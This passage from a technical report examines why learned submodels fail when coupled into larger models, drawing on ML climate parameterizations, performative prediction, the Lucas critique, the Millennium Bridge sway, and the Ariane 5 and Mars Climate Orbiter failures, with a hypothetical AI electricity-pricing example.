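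Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues found a way to predict some crashes before coupling. They calculated how strongly a network's output responds to small changes in each input, and combined these sensitivities with simplified equations for waves in the atmosphere. Networks caused crashes when they produced growing waves that travelled faster than 5 metres per second, but not when the growing waves stayed in place. As with the loop gain, they needed only one part's sensitivities and a rough description of the rest to identify an unstable combination. The calculation covers only small disturbances around a chosen state, so it can't predict the effect of a large one.

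The type of learned submodel can also affect whether a coupled run crashes. *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues, 2020) compared a neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. The network scored better offline at every height, but its coupled run crashed after about 7 days, while the forest's run completed the planned 10. A random forest predicts averages of outputs in its training data, so its predictions stay within the range of those outputs. This prevented a runaway error, but the forest's run still became too dry.

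Another approach is to build physical rules into the network. Yuval, O'Gorman and Hill (2020) did this for an idealised atmosphere in *Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization*, and got stable runs with several network designs and grid sizes.

In *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019), Rasp proposed training the network while it is coupled. A detailed simulation runs alongside the coupled model and stays close to its state, so the network receives correct answers for the states that its own errors create. Rasp demonstrated this only on Lorenz 96, a small set of equations that imitates some features of the atmosphere. A later model, NeuralGCM, trains its network on the errors that accumulate over several coupled steps. Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues report in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid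 Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) that NeuralGCM is mostly stable but still fails occasionally. NeuralGCM's training method requires a climate model through which a computer can calculate gradients, and most existing climate models would be hard to convert.

### Rules that restored stability

Hu and colleagues ran the main coupled experiments on the ClimSim data. Their networks replaced the whole calculation of clouds, storms and radiation in a coarse model with real continents. The researchers tested several designs and trained three versions of each in slightly different ways.

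All three versions of the simplest design crashed within three months. The U-Net, which better represents the vertical structure of a column, scored higher offline, and all its versions completed a simulated year. But the temperature error of some U-Nets grew to more than 10 degrees. The coupled model had filled the air near the top of the tropical troposphere with liquid cloud, at temperatures where water can only be ice. The training data contained no such cloud, so the networks had no examples of how to remove it.

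The researchers then added two rules. The first sets the proportions of liquid and ice from the temperature, with only ice below about −20 °C and only liquid above freezing. The second removes all cloud above the weather layer. Offline scores were similar overall with and without the first rule, and the second rule applied only in coupled runs. With both rules, the temperature error stayed around 2 degrees. Repeated runs of the original simulation differ by about 1 degree because tiny rounding differences grow.

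The constrained model ran for five years. Its average temperatures at each latitude and height in the lower atmosphere were within 2 degrees of the original simulation's, but the tropics were too dry. This bias appeared within days and lasted for years. A stable run can therefore still leave the validity region if its purpose requires accurate tropical humidity.

Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations*, used a neural network to replace a smaller part of a climate model, the formation of cloud droplets, ice, rain and snow. The network sometimes predicted slightly negative amounts of water, and uncorrected coupled runs crashed within days. Setting negative amounts to zero allowed runs of several years. Also limiting each predicted change to the range seen in training allowed runs to complete the full ten years tested. These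 two corrections typically affected fewer than 0.1 percent of grid points at any step, so rare errors were enough to crash the model.

Imposing a physical rule on a network can also introduce errors. When Sarauer and colleagues made the network conserve water exactly in every grid cell, the model stayed stable but put clouds at the wrong heights. The original equations conserve water over a whole column, including the rain that leaves it, but not in each cell.

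*Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering and evaluation* (2025) tests a learned scheme with a trigger, a step that decides whether storms form. In a coupled run, the scheme's average rainfall error was close to zero and smaller than an earlier version's.

### How well offline scores predict coupled runs

Sarauer and colleagues varied the amount of training data and the size of the network. The offline score, *R*², is the share of variation in the recorded outputs that the predictions account for, so a perfect network would score 1.

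| Training samples | Network parameters | Offline score | Length of stable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 340,000 | 0.674 | 5 days |
| 20 million | 6,700 | 0.681 | 2 months |
| 20 million | 87,500 | 0.713 | 2 years |
| 5 million | 340,000 | 0.722 | 1.3 years |
| 10 million | 340,000 | 0.733 | 6 years |
| 20 million | 340,000 | 0.742 | At least 10 years |

Sarauer and colleagues conclude that offline skill is not a good measure of online stability. Yet their offline scores rank the networks almost perfectly by how long their coupled runs lasted, with only the 1.3-year and 2-year runs out of order. But the scores don't provide a threshold for stability. The team had to run the coupled model to learn that a network scoring 0.733 would fail after six years and one scoring 0.742 would last for ten.

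The offline ranking also held online in *climt-paraformer* (2026), which tests learned storm schemes in an idealised atmosphere for ten years. The version that used the longest record of past states did worst both offline and online.

A much larger experiment had more mixed results. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks, 330 for each of nine configurations, and coupled each one to a model of an ocean-covered planet for a year. The table shows five of the configurations.

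| Configuration | Average offline heating error (degrees per day) | Runs that lasted a year | Median online temperature error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.93 | 43% | 3.5 degrees |
| Without the previous step's heating and moistening as inputs | 2.50 | 10% | 4.3 degrees |
| Trained to minimise absolute instead of squared errors | 1.91 | 75% | 4.6 degrees |
| Without dropout | 1.85 | 28% | 2.5 degrees |
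| Trained on three climates | 1.93 | 70% | 3.2 degrees |

Removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, lowered the offline error and made the surviving runs more accurate, but more runs crashed. Training on absolute errors also lowered the offline error, but fewer runs crashed and the surviving runs were less accurate. Training on three climates improved both online measures without a detectable change in the standard offline test, so choosing a configuration by offline error would have missed this improvement.

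Within a single configuration, offline error is often a better guide to online error. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 if the networks rank in the same order on both, was 0.86 for the standard configuration. It fell to 0.35 without dropout and 0.31 without the previous step's values. These figures leave out crashed runs, so they are of little use for predicting which networks will crash.

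The same team and others later tested designs from a public competition in which about 700 teams sought the best offline score on the ClimSim data. Hundreds of teams beat the U-Net. In *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) rebuilt five of the winning designs and trained them and the U-Net with the same inputs and settings. Most of the winners' lead disappeared. They then ran 90 networks coupled to the climate model for four or five simulated years.

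Most runs were stable, a substantial improvement on the crashes of 2018 to 2020. When the networks were given extra inputs, including recent changes in the atmosphere, every design improved offline, but the online results differed widely between designs. The Squeezeformer, which had the best offline scores, crashed within ten simulated days. ConvNeXt had drifted badly without the extra inputs but had the lowest temperature error with them. Networks that differed only in their random starting values sometimes had different outcomes.

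Some biases were much easier to predict. All the designs had similar patterns of error offline, and nearly all had similar patterns online, including too little moisture in the tropics. Trying another design is therefore unlikely to reveal such an error. These tests also compare the designs with another simulation rather than with the real atmosphere.

Offline scores are useful for choosing which similar networks to couple first, but they can't replace the coupled test. A handful of coupled runs may also be too few to compare designs. Lin, Yu and colleagues estimate that detecting the small effect of leaving out ozone as an input takes 384 networks per configuration, but detecting the effect of dropout takes only 29.

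### Reusing samples from separate tests

Coupled tests are expensive, so engineers have looked for ways to reuse results from the separate ones. Amaral, Allaire and Willcox (2014), in *A decomposition-based approach to uncertainty analysis of feed-forward multicomponent systems*, do this by reweighting samples. A team first runs its submodel on inputs drawn from a distribution *q* of its own choosing. Once the upstream submodels are known, they determine the distribution *p* of the inputs in the composite. Each old sample then gets the weight

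$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

so inputs that are more common in the composite than in the test count for more. Nobody has to run the submodel again.

Reweighting works only if *q*(*x*) is greater than zero wherever *p*(*x*) is. The separate samples must cover every region the composite visits, because reweighting can't replace missing samples.

Suppose the district's cable team ran its model 10,000 times, with currents spread evenly from 150 to 300 amperes. In the composite, the current is spread evenly between 200 and 300 amperes 90 percent of the time, and between 350 and 400 amperes during the cheapest 10 percent. Suppose also that the formula *I*²/1500 happens to hold at the higher currents.

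| | Reweighted samples | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Average temperature rise | 42.2 degrees | 47.4 degrees |
| 95 percent margin of error | ±0.2 degrees | |
| Share of time above 60 degrees | 0% | 10% |

About 6,700 of the samples lie between 200 and 300 amperes, so the usual margin of error is tiny, but it measures only how well the samples represent the region they cover. Another 10,000 runs from the same range would shrink the margin without correcting the error in the estimate.

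If the team knows *p*, it can check the average of the weights, which should be about 1. Here the 6,700 samples have a weight of 1.35 and the others have a weight of zero, so the average is 0.9, which shows that a tenth of the composite's inputs are missing. Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 before anyone looks at them would hide this.

In *A Domain Decomposition Approach for Uncertainty Analysis*, Liao and Willcox (2015) apply the same kind of weighting to a physical region divided into smaller pieces. They solve the equations for each piece in advance, then weight the stored solutions to get results for the whole region.

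Feedback makes the condition harder to check because *p* then depends on the submodel's own errors. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the liquid clouds appeared only after coupling. A team that calculated *p* from the original simulation would have found no liquid cloud at those temperatures and might have concluded that the training data covered everything.

### Emulators that pass on their uncertainty

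Some learned submodels calculate their own uncertainty. For example, a Gaussian-process emulator, a fast statistical substitute for a slow computer model, gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for each input. The standard deviation is small near the training runs and larger between or beyond them.

*Linked Gaussian Process Emulation for Systems of Computer Models using Matérn Kernels* (2019) joins such emulators in systems without feedback. The downstream emulator receives a distribution of possible inputs instead of a single number. If *m*(*I*) and *σ*²(*I*) are the cable emulator's estimate and variance for a current *I*, the variance of the composite's temperature *T* is

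$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(I)]+\operatorname{Var}[m(I)].$$

The first term is the cable emulator's own uncertainty, averaged over the possible currents. The second comes from uncertainty in the current. Near 225 amperes, an extra ampere raises the temperature by 0.3 degrees, so a standard deviation of 10 amperes in the current contributes 3 degrees. If the cable emulator's own standard deviation is 4 degrees, the total standard deviation is √(3² + 4²) = 5 degrees.

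Such an emulator usually gives a warning outside its training range because its standard deviation grows, but only up to a limit. Far from the training runs, a standard emulator returns to a default mean and standard deviation. If its builders took both from training runs spread evenly between 0 and 300 amperes, then at 600 amperes it would predict about 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 18, while the cable formula gives 240. The large standard deviation correctly indicates that the emulator has little information, but using it to bound the temperature would give a badly wrong answer.

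Joining emulators also affects where they need training data. Carefully spread outside inputs can produce badly placed inputs for a submodel further inside, and *Linked Gaussian Process Emulation* reports that this can make the result inaccurate. In the district, evenly spaced prices would give evenly spaced currents, but an upstream model with a sudden jump could leave a wide gap between currents. An emulator's uncertainty also leaves out the error of the slow computer model it approximates.

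### Monitoring inputs at run time

Simple range monitors, like those Braun and colleagues proposed, can also check whether each input to a learned submodel lies between that variable's lowest and highest values in the training data.

A more elaborate monitor can stabilise a coupled climate model. In *Machine-learned climate model corrections from a global storm-resolving model* (2022), learned corrections improved a coarse model's temperature and rainfall, but when the researchers added one for the winds, temperature errors grew quickly within seven days and the model eventually became unstable. *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection* (2022) adds a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data in all the monitored variables together. When a column's state falls outside it, the program switches the learned correction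 off. In a year-long run, this gave better temperature and rainfall predictions than the coarse model alone or with the correction always on.

The method could fall back on a complete physical model because the network only corrected that model. Switching off a network that has replaced the physics would leave the composite without a model of that part. A proof about a composite with a fallback also has to cover operation with the network on, operation with it off, and the switches between the two.

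A monitor that checks each input's range separately can miss unusual combinations. Suppose a learned household model takes the price and the outdoor temperature as inputs, and high prices nearly always came with cold evenings in its training data (a correlation of −0.9). The AI system now sets a low price on a cold evening. If both values are 1.5 standard deviations below average, each is well within its own range, so the monitor raises no alarm. But if the two inputs follow a joint bell-shaped distribution, a combination at least this unusual would occur about once in six billion evenings. A monitor that accounts for the correlation would raise an alarm.

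Something similar may have happened to Sarauer and colleagues. Their training data covered only 12 days of one northern winter but included temperatures from 180 to 320 kelvin and humidity from zero to beyond saturation. They therefore expected the network to work in all seasons. After tuning, the coupled model matched January observations as well as the version with the original equations, but its July error was more than twice as large. They suspect, but have not yet tested, that the network had fitted conditions specific to January. If so, the July inputs could have been combinations that were missing from the training data, even though each value was within the training range.

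Covering every combination of inputs is hard. The network has eight inputs per grid cell, and dividing each into ten intervals gives 100 million combinations, five times the number of training samples. Physics rules out many of these, so a joint monitor has to learn which combinations are normal, and the boundary it learns is an estimate from limited data.

Even a perfect joint monitor can check only the variables it receives, so it would miss the golf ball's dimples, as the simpler checks did. Monitors on separate submodels also miss new combinations of conditions across submodels. High demand may be normal for the household model and dry soil normal for the cable model, so neither monitor raises an alarm the first time both occur on the same evening.

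## Studies of models of people joined to models of things

How the soil around a cable conducts heat does not depend on who sets the price of electricity, but households can buy timers and then respond differently to the same price. A monitor that checks only inputs would miss this change in how households respond.

### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem when they used statistical models of whole economies to advise governments. They estimated equations for spending, investment and wages from past data, then evaluated a new policy by changing the policy variables and running the same equations forward. Lucas objected in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such equations summarise decisions people made under the old policy. Those decisions depended partly on what people expected, and a new policy gives them reason to expect something else, so a relation estimated under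 one policy need not hold under another.

In his notation, the economy's next state is

$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta(\lambda),e_t),$$

where *y* is the present state, *x* the policy variables and *e* chance. The parameters *θ* describe people's behaviour, and *λ* describes the rule that sets the policy. The usual practice treated *θ* as fixed, while Lucas made it depend on *λ*.

One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect had assumed that firms expect the credit to last. A firm that expects it to end soon has a reason to buy now what it would have bought later. Lucas calculated that a credit that governments often introduce but soon withdraw could have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. For a credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one, the ratio is about 4.5. These figures come from a simple theoretical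 model in which firms adjust within a year, so they are only rough estimates. The rate of the credit is the same in each case, so a validity region that listed only the tested rates would not distinguish them.

Some predictions still hold in another of Lucas's examples, where a government adds random amounts with an average of zero to people's incomes. The old equation still gives the right average spending, but the wrong variance. He also accepted that the models forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors.

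### Households under an automated price

The district's household team fitted *D* = 300 − 4*p* in a year when the price changed once a season. Suppose that households can also move some of their use to cheaper hours. For each penny by which the present price is below the price *p̄* they expect for the rest of the day, they use another 8 kilowatts now:

$$D=300-4p-8(p-\bar p).$$

When the price stays the same all season, *p* equals *p̄* and the last term is zero. The team's data then fit the old equation and contain no information about the 8, no matter how many fixed-price seasons they cover.

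Now the AI system changes the price every half-hour, and households expect 33 pence for the rest of the day. When the price drops to 28 pence, the old equation predicts 188 kilowatts, but households use 228. The current reaches 342 amperes, above the 300 that the cable team tested, although 28 pence is inside the calculated range of 27.5 to 40.

Raising the lower limit doesn't fully solve this. At 32 pence, households use 180 kilowatts if they expect 33 pence later, and 204 if they expect 36. At 204 kilowatts, the current reaches 306 amperes. Whether 32 pence is allowed therefore depends on the rule that sets the other prices.

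The feedback loop also changes, because a one-penny change in price now moves demand by 12 kilowatts instead of 4, as long as the expected price stays the same. If the AI system raises the price by 0.1 pence for each extra ampere, the loop gain rises from 0.6 to 1.8, and a loop that looked stable produces growing swings.

### When repeated refitting settles down

Refitting the household model to the new data leads to new prices, and households respond to those too, so one refit may not be enough. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this cycle formally and calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

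Let 𝒟(*θ*) be the distribution of data that results when people respond to a model with parameters *θ*. Refitting repeatedly means choosing

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

where the loss *ℓ* measures how badly the model fits an observation *Z*. A model is performatively stable if refitting it to the data it produces leaves it unchanged.

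Three numbers determine whether the process is certain to reach such a model. Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the distribution of the data by at most *ε*. The slope of the loss changes by at most *β* for each unit of change in the parameters or the data, and the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least *γ*. Perdomo and colleagues prove that refitting converges to a single stable model if

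$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, so this condition also requires a loop gain to be less than 1.

For a single forecast judged by its squared error, *β* equals *γ* and the condition is *ε* < 1. Suppose a program forecasts the district's evening demand and refits every week, and the AI system adds 0.15 pence to the evening price for each extra kilowatt in the forecast. If each extra penny cuts demand by 4 kilowatts, *ε* is 0.6, and a forecast that starts 10 kilowatts above its stable value is 6 below it after one refit and 3.6 above it after two. If each extra penny cuts demand by 12 kilowatts, *ε* is 1.8, and the same forecast is 18 kilowatts below its stable value after one refit and about 32 above it after two.

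Refitting can also cycle forever. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the forecast is at least one half and 1 when it is lower, so the refitted forecasts alternate between 1 and 0. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that refitting can fail to converge if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. When each refit uses a limited sample, their guarantee requires *ε* to be less than half of *γ*/*β*, so it would not cover the district's loop with *ε* = 0.6.

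Later work covers more cases. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that refitting on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the guarantees to neural networks, but needs a stronger assumption about how people respond.

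A model can be stable without having the smallest average error. For example, a coin's chance of heads might be 70 percent, plus one percentage point for every ten by which the announced forecast exceeds 50 percent. A forecast of 72.2 percent is stable because announcing it makes the true chance 72.2 percent. A forecast of 75 percent raises the true chance to only 72.5 percent, yet its average squared error is slightly smaller, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A safety proof needs the forecast that matches the true chance, which here is the stable one. Even an accurate forecast may predict an unsafe outcome, such as an overloaded cable.

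The theory also assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. Households that buy timers in the second year break this assumption. Perdomo and colleagues tested their methods on real credit records but used a formula for how applicants respond to the lender's model. For a real population, someone would still have to measure *ε*.

### The Millennium Bridge

Engineers did measure how people respond on London's Millennium Bridge. The footbridge opened on 10 June 2000 with up to 2,000 people on it at once, swayed from side to side, and closed two days later. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from Arup, the firm that designed the bridge's structure, describes what followed. The vertical movements had stayed within the predicted limits, so the structural model was adequate for vertical movement. Engineers also knew how people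 push on a floor that stays still. The sideways push is about a tenth of the vertical one, and they assumed that the pushes of people walking out of step would have a negligible effect. Neither the structural model nor the model of people's pushes represented how people walk when the floor moves sideways.

Arup tested people on moving platforms in two laboratories, then had crowds walk on the bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000. From the bridge's recorded movements, the engineers calculated the force the walkers exerted. On average, each walker pushed in the direction the bridge was moving with a force proportional to its velocity, which acts as negative damping.

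This gives a critical number of walkers, which Low and Burnton, in *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, derive from an equation by Dallard, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2001), in *The London Millennium Footbridge*. For each unit of velocity, the bridge's own damping resists with a force of 4*πcfM*. Here *f* is the frequency of the sway, *M* the mass that in effect takes part in it, and *c* the damping as a fraction of the amount that would prevent any swinging. Each walker adds a force *k* per unit of velocity. The factor *μ* allows for walkers near the ends of the span, where the bridge moves less. The two effects cancel when

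$$N=\frac{4\pi cfM}{\mu k}.$$

For a span that sways in the shape of half a sine wave, *μ* is ½. The tests gave *k* as about 300 newtons per metre per second.

A disturbance dies out with fewer than *N* walkers, but with more it can grow until people have to stop and hold on to the railings. A bridge can therefore carry crowds slightly smaller than *N* for years without any sign of the problem. Other bridges had already swayed in this way, including Auckland's harbour bridge during a demonstration in 1975, but few bridge engineers knew about it.

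The formula needs accurate inputs. For the north span, *Crowd synchrony on the Millennium Bridge* (Strogatz, Abrams and colleagues, 2005) uses a mass of 113,000 kilograms and a damping coefficient of 11,000 kilograms per second, which corresponds to 4*πcfM*. These values give a critical number of about 73, whereas a crowd test put it at about 160. A later model with the same mass uses a damping coefficient of about 29,000, which gives 195.

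Strogatz and colleagues explain the swaying by synchronised steps. In their model, each person has a natural walking rhythm, which the bridge's movement pulls towards its own. People step at random until the crowd exceeds a critical size, when swaying and synchrony emerge together. With their parameters, the critical size is about 150. They had estimated one parameter, people's sensitivity to the movement, from crowd tests on the same bridge, so the agreement with those tests is not independent evidence. Without further adjustment, the model also reproduced how fast the swaying grew and how large it became.

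*Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation* (Belykh, Bocian and colleagues, 2021) argues that synchronised steps result from the swaying. When two people step at the same moment in mirror image, their sideways pushes cancel on a still bridge. If the bridge moves left during the step, one person's leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the side, while the other's leans further and pushes more. The net force points left, the direction in which the bridge is already moving.

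One study simulated three models of people walking on a bridge, adding people one at a time. The bridge began to sway when the total damping became negative, even in a model whose walkers could not synchronise. In the other two models, synchrony increased only after the swaying began. The study's review of about 30 bridges also found little evidence of synchronised steps. On Bristol's Clifton Suspension Bridge, a crowd excited two sideways movements at once, and neither matched the average walking rhythm.

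This evidence favours Belykh and colleagues. If synchronised steps were the cause, a bridge that sways at 0.4 cycles per second would be safe, because few people would walk slowly enough to match it. If synchronisation is not needed, the same bridge could be dangerous. The two models of people therefore give the composite different validity regions. The formula for *N* depends less on which model is right, since it uses only the measured force, but the tests behind it covered frequencies from 0.48 to 1.03 cycles per second.

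### Electricity demand in a lockdown

In spring 2020, a lockdown changed electricity demand in France, much as in Dalrymple's example for ARIA. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested how the lockdown affected forecast accuracy. Its standard model used the calendar, the temperature and recent demand, but had no variable for a lockdown. The table gives the average percentage error.

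| Forecasting method | Before lockdown | First month | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with the date of the break | | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Standard model adjusted with Italian data | | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Standard model treating every day as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

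The Kalman filter adjusts the weights of the standard model's components as new data arrive. It worked much better when the researchers gave it the date of the lockdown and let the weights change sharply on that day. Italy had locked down a week earlier, and its data helped in the first two days, when France had almost no lockdown data of its own. Later, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and the adjustment based on Italian data became misleading.

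The combination gives more weight to methods that have recently done well. The Saturday model was poor by itself, but including it cut the combination's first-month error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent, because it predicted too little demand while the others predicted too much. All these forecasts used measured temperatures instead of weather forecasts, so errors in real use would be somewhat larger.

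Updating repaired most of the damage, but only after the change had begun. The filter assumes that the weights drift by random amounts, the same assumption Lucas used to explain why economic models forecast well over short periods. Over a long period, such drift has no limit, so a forecast for tomorrow can be accurate without supporting a guarantee for next year.

### Epidemics with and without a behavioural response

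The lockdown was an outside shock to the electricity model, but in an epidemic model the behaviour and disease submodels influence each other, because infections make people more careful and careful people spread fewer infections. *Modeling the impact of hospitalization-induced behavioral changes on SARS-COV-2 spread* (2025) tests what happens without this feedback. A model with no behavioural response, fitted to hospital admissions in New York City, matched the first wave of 2020 reasonably well but failed to capture the second.

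A fixed parameter can probably represent the effect of caution during one wave. Suppose caution reduces the number of people each infected person infects from 1.5 to 0.9. A model that attributes the whole reduction to official restrictions can fit the decline equally well, but it will be wrong when hospitals empty and people relax while the restrictions remain. The New York estimates are consistent with this kind of misattribution. For one early control measure, the model without behaviour estimated a much higher effectiveness than the model with behaviour, which estimated 26 percent. The two models gave similar estimates for later phases.

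*Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) treats compliance with protective measures as a variable that rises with the perceived risk of infection and falls with the burden of complying. The study estimates these incentives from US hospital data and makes new forecasts every month. The model explicitly includes feedback between behavior and infection that would otherwise be omitted, but admissions alone may not show whether people's caution or the disease itself has changed.

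### Making the human part robust

Lucas considered forecasting people's response to government policy "entirely operational" if the government follows a stable rule that people understand. The modeller has to estimate how behaviour depends on the rule, rather than estimate a single set of behavioural parameters. *Rational expectations and policy evaluation in macroeconometric models* applies this idea to two existing models of the US economy by letting people's expectations respond to the policy being simulated.

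The district's equation with *p̄* is a simple model of this kind. Its coefficients 4 and 8 might stay the same under many pricing rules. To estimate the coefficient 8, the team would need a trial in which prices vary within the day. Publishing the pricing rule would make *p̄* easier to predict.

The people who set a policy can also change it. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman reports an argument that Lucas's strategy is open to Lucas's own critique, and proposes modelling the choice of policy too. If the district's operators retrain the AI system every few months, households may come to expect that, and their response measured under one published rule may not last.

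A different approach is to find the limits of what people can do. If a footbridge stays stable within those limits, its designers don't need a detailed theory of how people walk. Crowding sets one limit, because above about 1.8 people per square metre people can't walk freely, so they push less. Walking speed sets another. Low and Burnton learned that the fastest marching unit in the British Army takes 140 steps a minute, which pushes a bridge sideways 1.17 times a second, so they consider 1.3 times a second a reasonable upper limit for design.

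This robustness costs money. For the repair of the Millennium Bridge, Arup assumed 2 people per square metre, although the peak on opening day was 1.3 to 1.5. At the assumed density, the central span needed more than 20 percent of the damping that would prevent any swinging, while a welded steel bridge may have only 0.3 percent by itself. The critical number grows with the square root of the mass, so doubling it by adding mass alone requires four times the mass. For a cycle bridge in Amsterdam, the designers and their client settled for 0.5 people per square metre because a higher figure would have added disproportionate costs.

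Suppose the team knows only that households shift between 0 and 8 kilowatts per penny, and that the price they expect lies somewhere in the allowed range. In the worst case they expect 40 pence, and the price must then be at least about 35.8 pence to keep the current at or below 300 amperes. This shrinks the allowed range from 12.5 pence to 4.2. If the AI system must also keep the price no more than 2 pence below the one households expect, the lower limit falls to 31.5 pence and the range widens to 8.5. Restricting the AI system can thus make up for some of the missing knowledge about people.

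### What a validity statement about people has to name

The statement "valid for prices of 10 to 40 pence" leaves out most of what the household model depends on. A checkable statement would need at least the following entries.

| Entry | Conditions when the team collected its data | A change that would require a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in force | One price per season | A new price every half-hour |
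| Incentives | Households pay only for the electricity they use | The supplier pays them to use less at peak times |
| Information | Households see the price on a quarterly bill | A phone app shows tomorrow's prices |
| Time for adaptation | One year of data, with few timers or home batteries | Timers become common in the second year |

These entries need different checks. The policy is a property of the AI system, so the verifier can prove that the system changes the price only once a season, or keeps it within 2 pence of a published figure. The verifier cannot prove the incentives or the information, but an auditor can check them by reading the supply contracts and finding out what the app displays.

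Time is the hardest entry to check, because people can keep adapting while everything else stays the same. Adaptation may take seconds for a pilot and years for a household. The team can record how long it observed people after the last change, set a date for repeating the test, and count timers and batteries in the meantime.

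## Accident investigations where an assumption failed at an interface

Entries like these help only if someone writes them down and someone else checks them. Official accident reports describe projects where engineers missed one of these steps. For three well-known accidents, the reports are detailed enough to establish what the engineers assumed, where they wrote it down, and at which interface the assumption failed. One can then ask whether a program that compares stated regions, as contract tools do, would have caught the problem. All three accidents involved built systems, so one also has to work out the corresponding error in a world model.

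### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996. About 30 seconds after lift-off, both of its inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's orientation and movement, stopped working. The rocket swerved, broke up and exploded.

According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the inertial reference units on Ariane 5 ran almost the same software as those on Ariane 4. One part of the software aligned the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that a late hold in the countdown would not mean repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 did not need this feature, but its engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

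The alignment software calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. It then converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value was too large and the conversion failed. The computer then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran the same software on the same flight.

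Engineers had looked for this kind of failure. They found seven variables that might cause one, but protected only four in order to keep the computer's workload below 80 percent. They judged that the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. For horizontal bias, this was true on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the value had never exceeded 10,000 on Ariane 4, for example, an engineer could reasonably have called that a large margin, but a fivefold increase would have taken the value to 50,000.

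Project partners at several levels had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected. The board found no reference to their reasons in the source code, and the volume of documentation hid the assumption from outside reviewers. The inertial unit's specification listed no restrictions on the unit's use, and the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of it, so it lacked both of the statements that a program would have needed to compare.

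The violation occurred at the interface between the rocket's motion and the inertial unit. A mechanical check would have caught it, given the limit of 32,767, the formula for horizontal bias, and the planned trajectory for the first 40 seconds. None of these inputs required new research. The board recommended that engineers state every restriction on a unit's use, check the range of every internal variable, and include the trajectory in specifications and test requirements. Following these recommendations would provide much of the input for such a check.

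A second interface failed moments later. The active unit sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which read it as flight data. The computer then swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. A label separating diagnostics from measurements could have prevented this mistake, but the rocket would still have had no guidance.

The closest equivalent of a world-model error was in the tests. The project ran many simulations of the complete flight, but used software in place of the two inertial units. The original plan included the real units, but the project dropped them in 1992, partly because it considered them fully qualified by their own tests and partly because the test signals would have been too imprecise. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought a less accurate simulation with the real units would have been better.

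The simulated flights therefore contained a submodel that kept supplying good data in conditions where the real unit would shut down. A proof that the flight was safe in that simulation could have been correct without ruling out the explosion. After the accident, investigators ran the real software with the actual flight's trajectory, and the failure reappeared.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars on 23 September 1999 on a path too low for it to survive. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had steered it using a model of its trajectory. The model's inputs included the small push the spacecraft received whenever it fired its thrusters to slow its reaction wheels, which spin to control its orientation. A separate program on the ground calculated these pushes and wrote them to a file.

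NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains that the interface specification required the thruster data file to use newton-seconds, but the program that wrote the file used pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the trajectory model used less than a quarter of the actual impulse from each thruster firing.

Small errors in velocity matter on a nine-month journey. A spacecraft moving one millimetre per second faster than its navigators think will be more than 8 kilometres from its expected position after 100 days. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, because the solar array was on one side of the spacecraft and sunlight pushed on it unevenly. Engineers had planned to cancel this effect by flipping the spacecraft every day, then decided that the flip was unnecessary. The navigators, who thought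 the spacecraft resembled an earlier one with symmetrical arrays, did not hear about the decision.

The right document specified the required unit, and the navigators relied on it, but nobody checked that the file complied. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) attributes the loss to this gap in verification and validation. The navigators also needed the firing rate but never received it.

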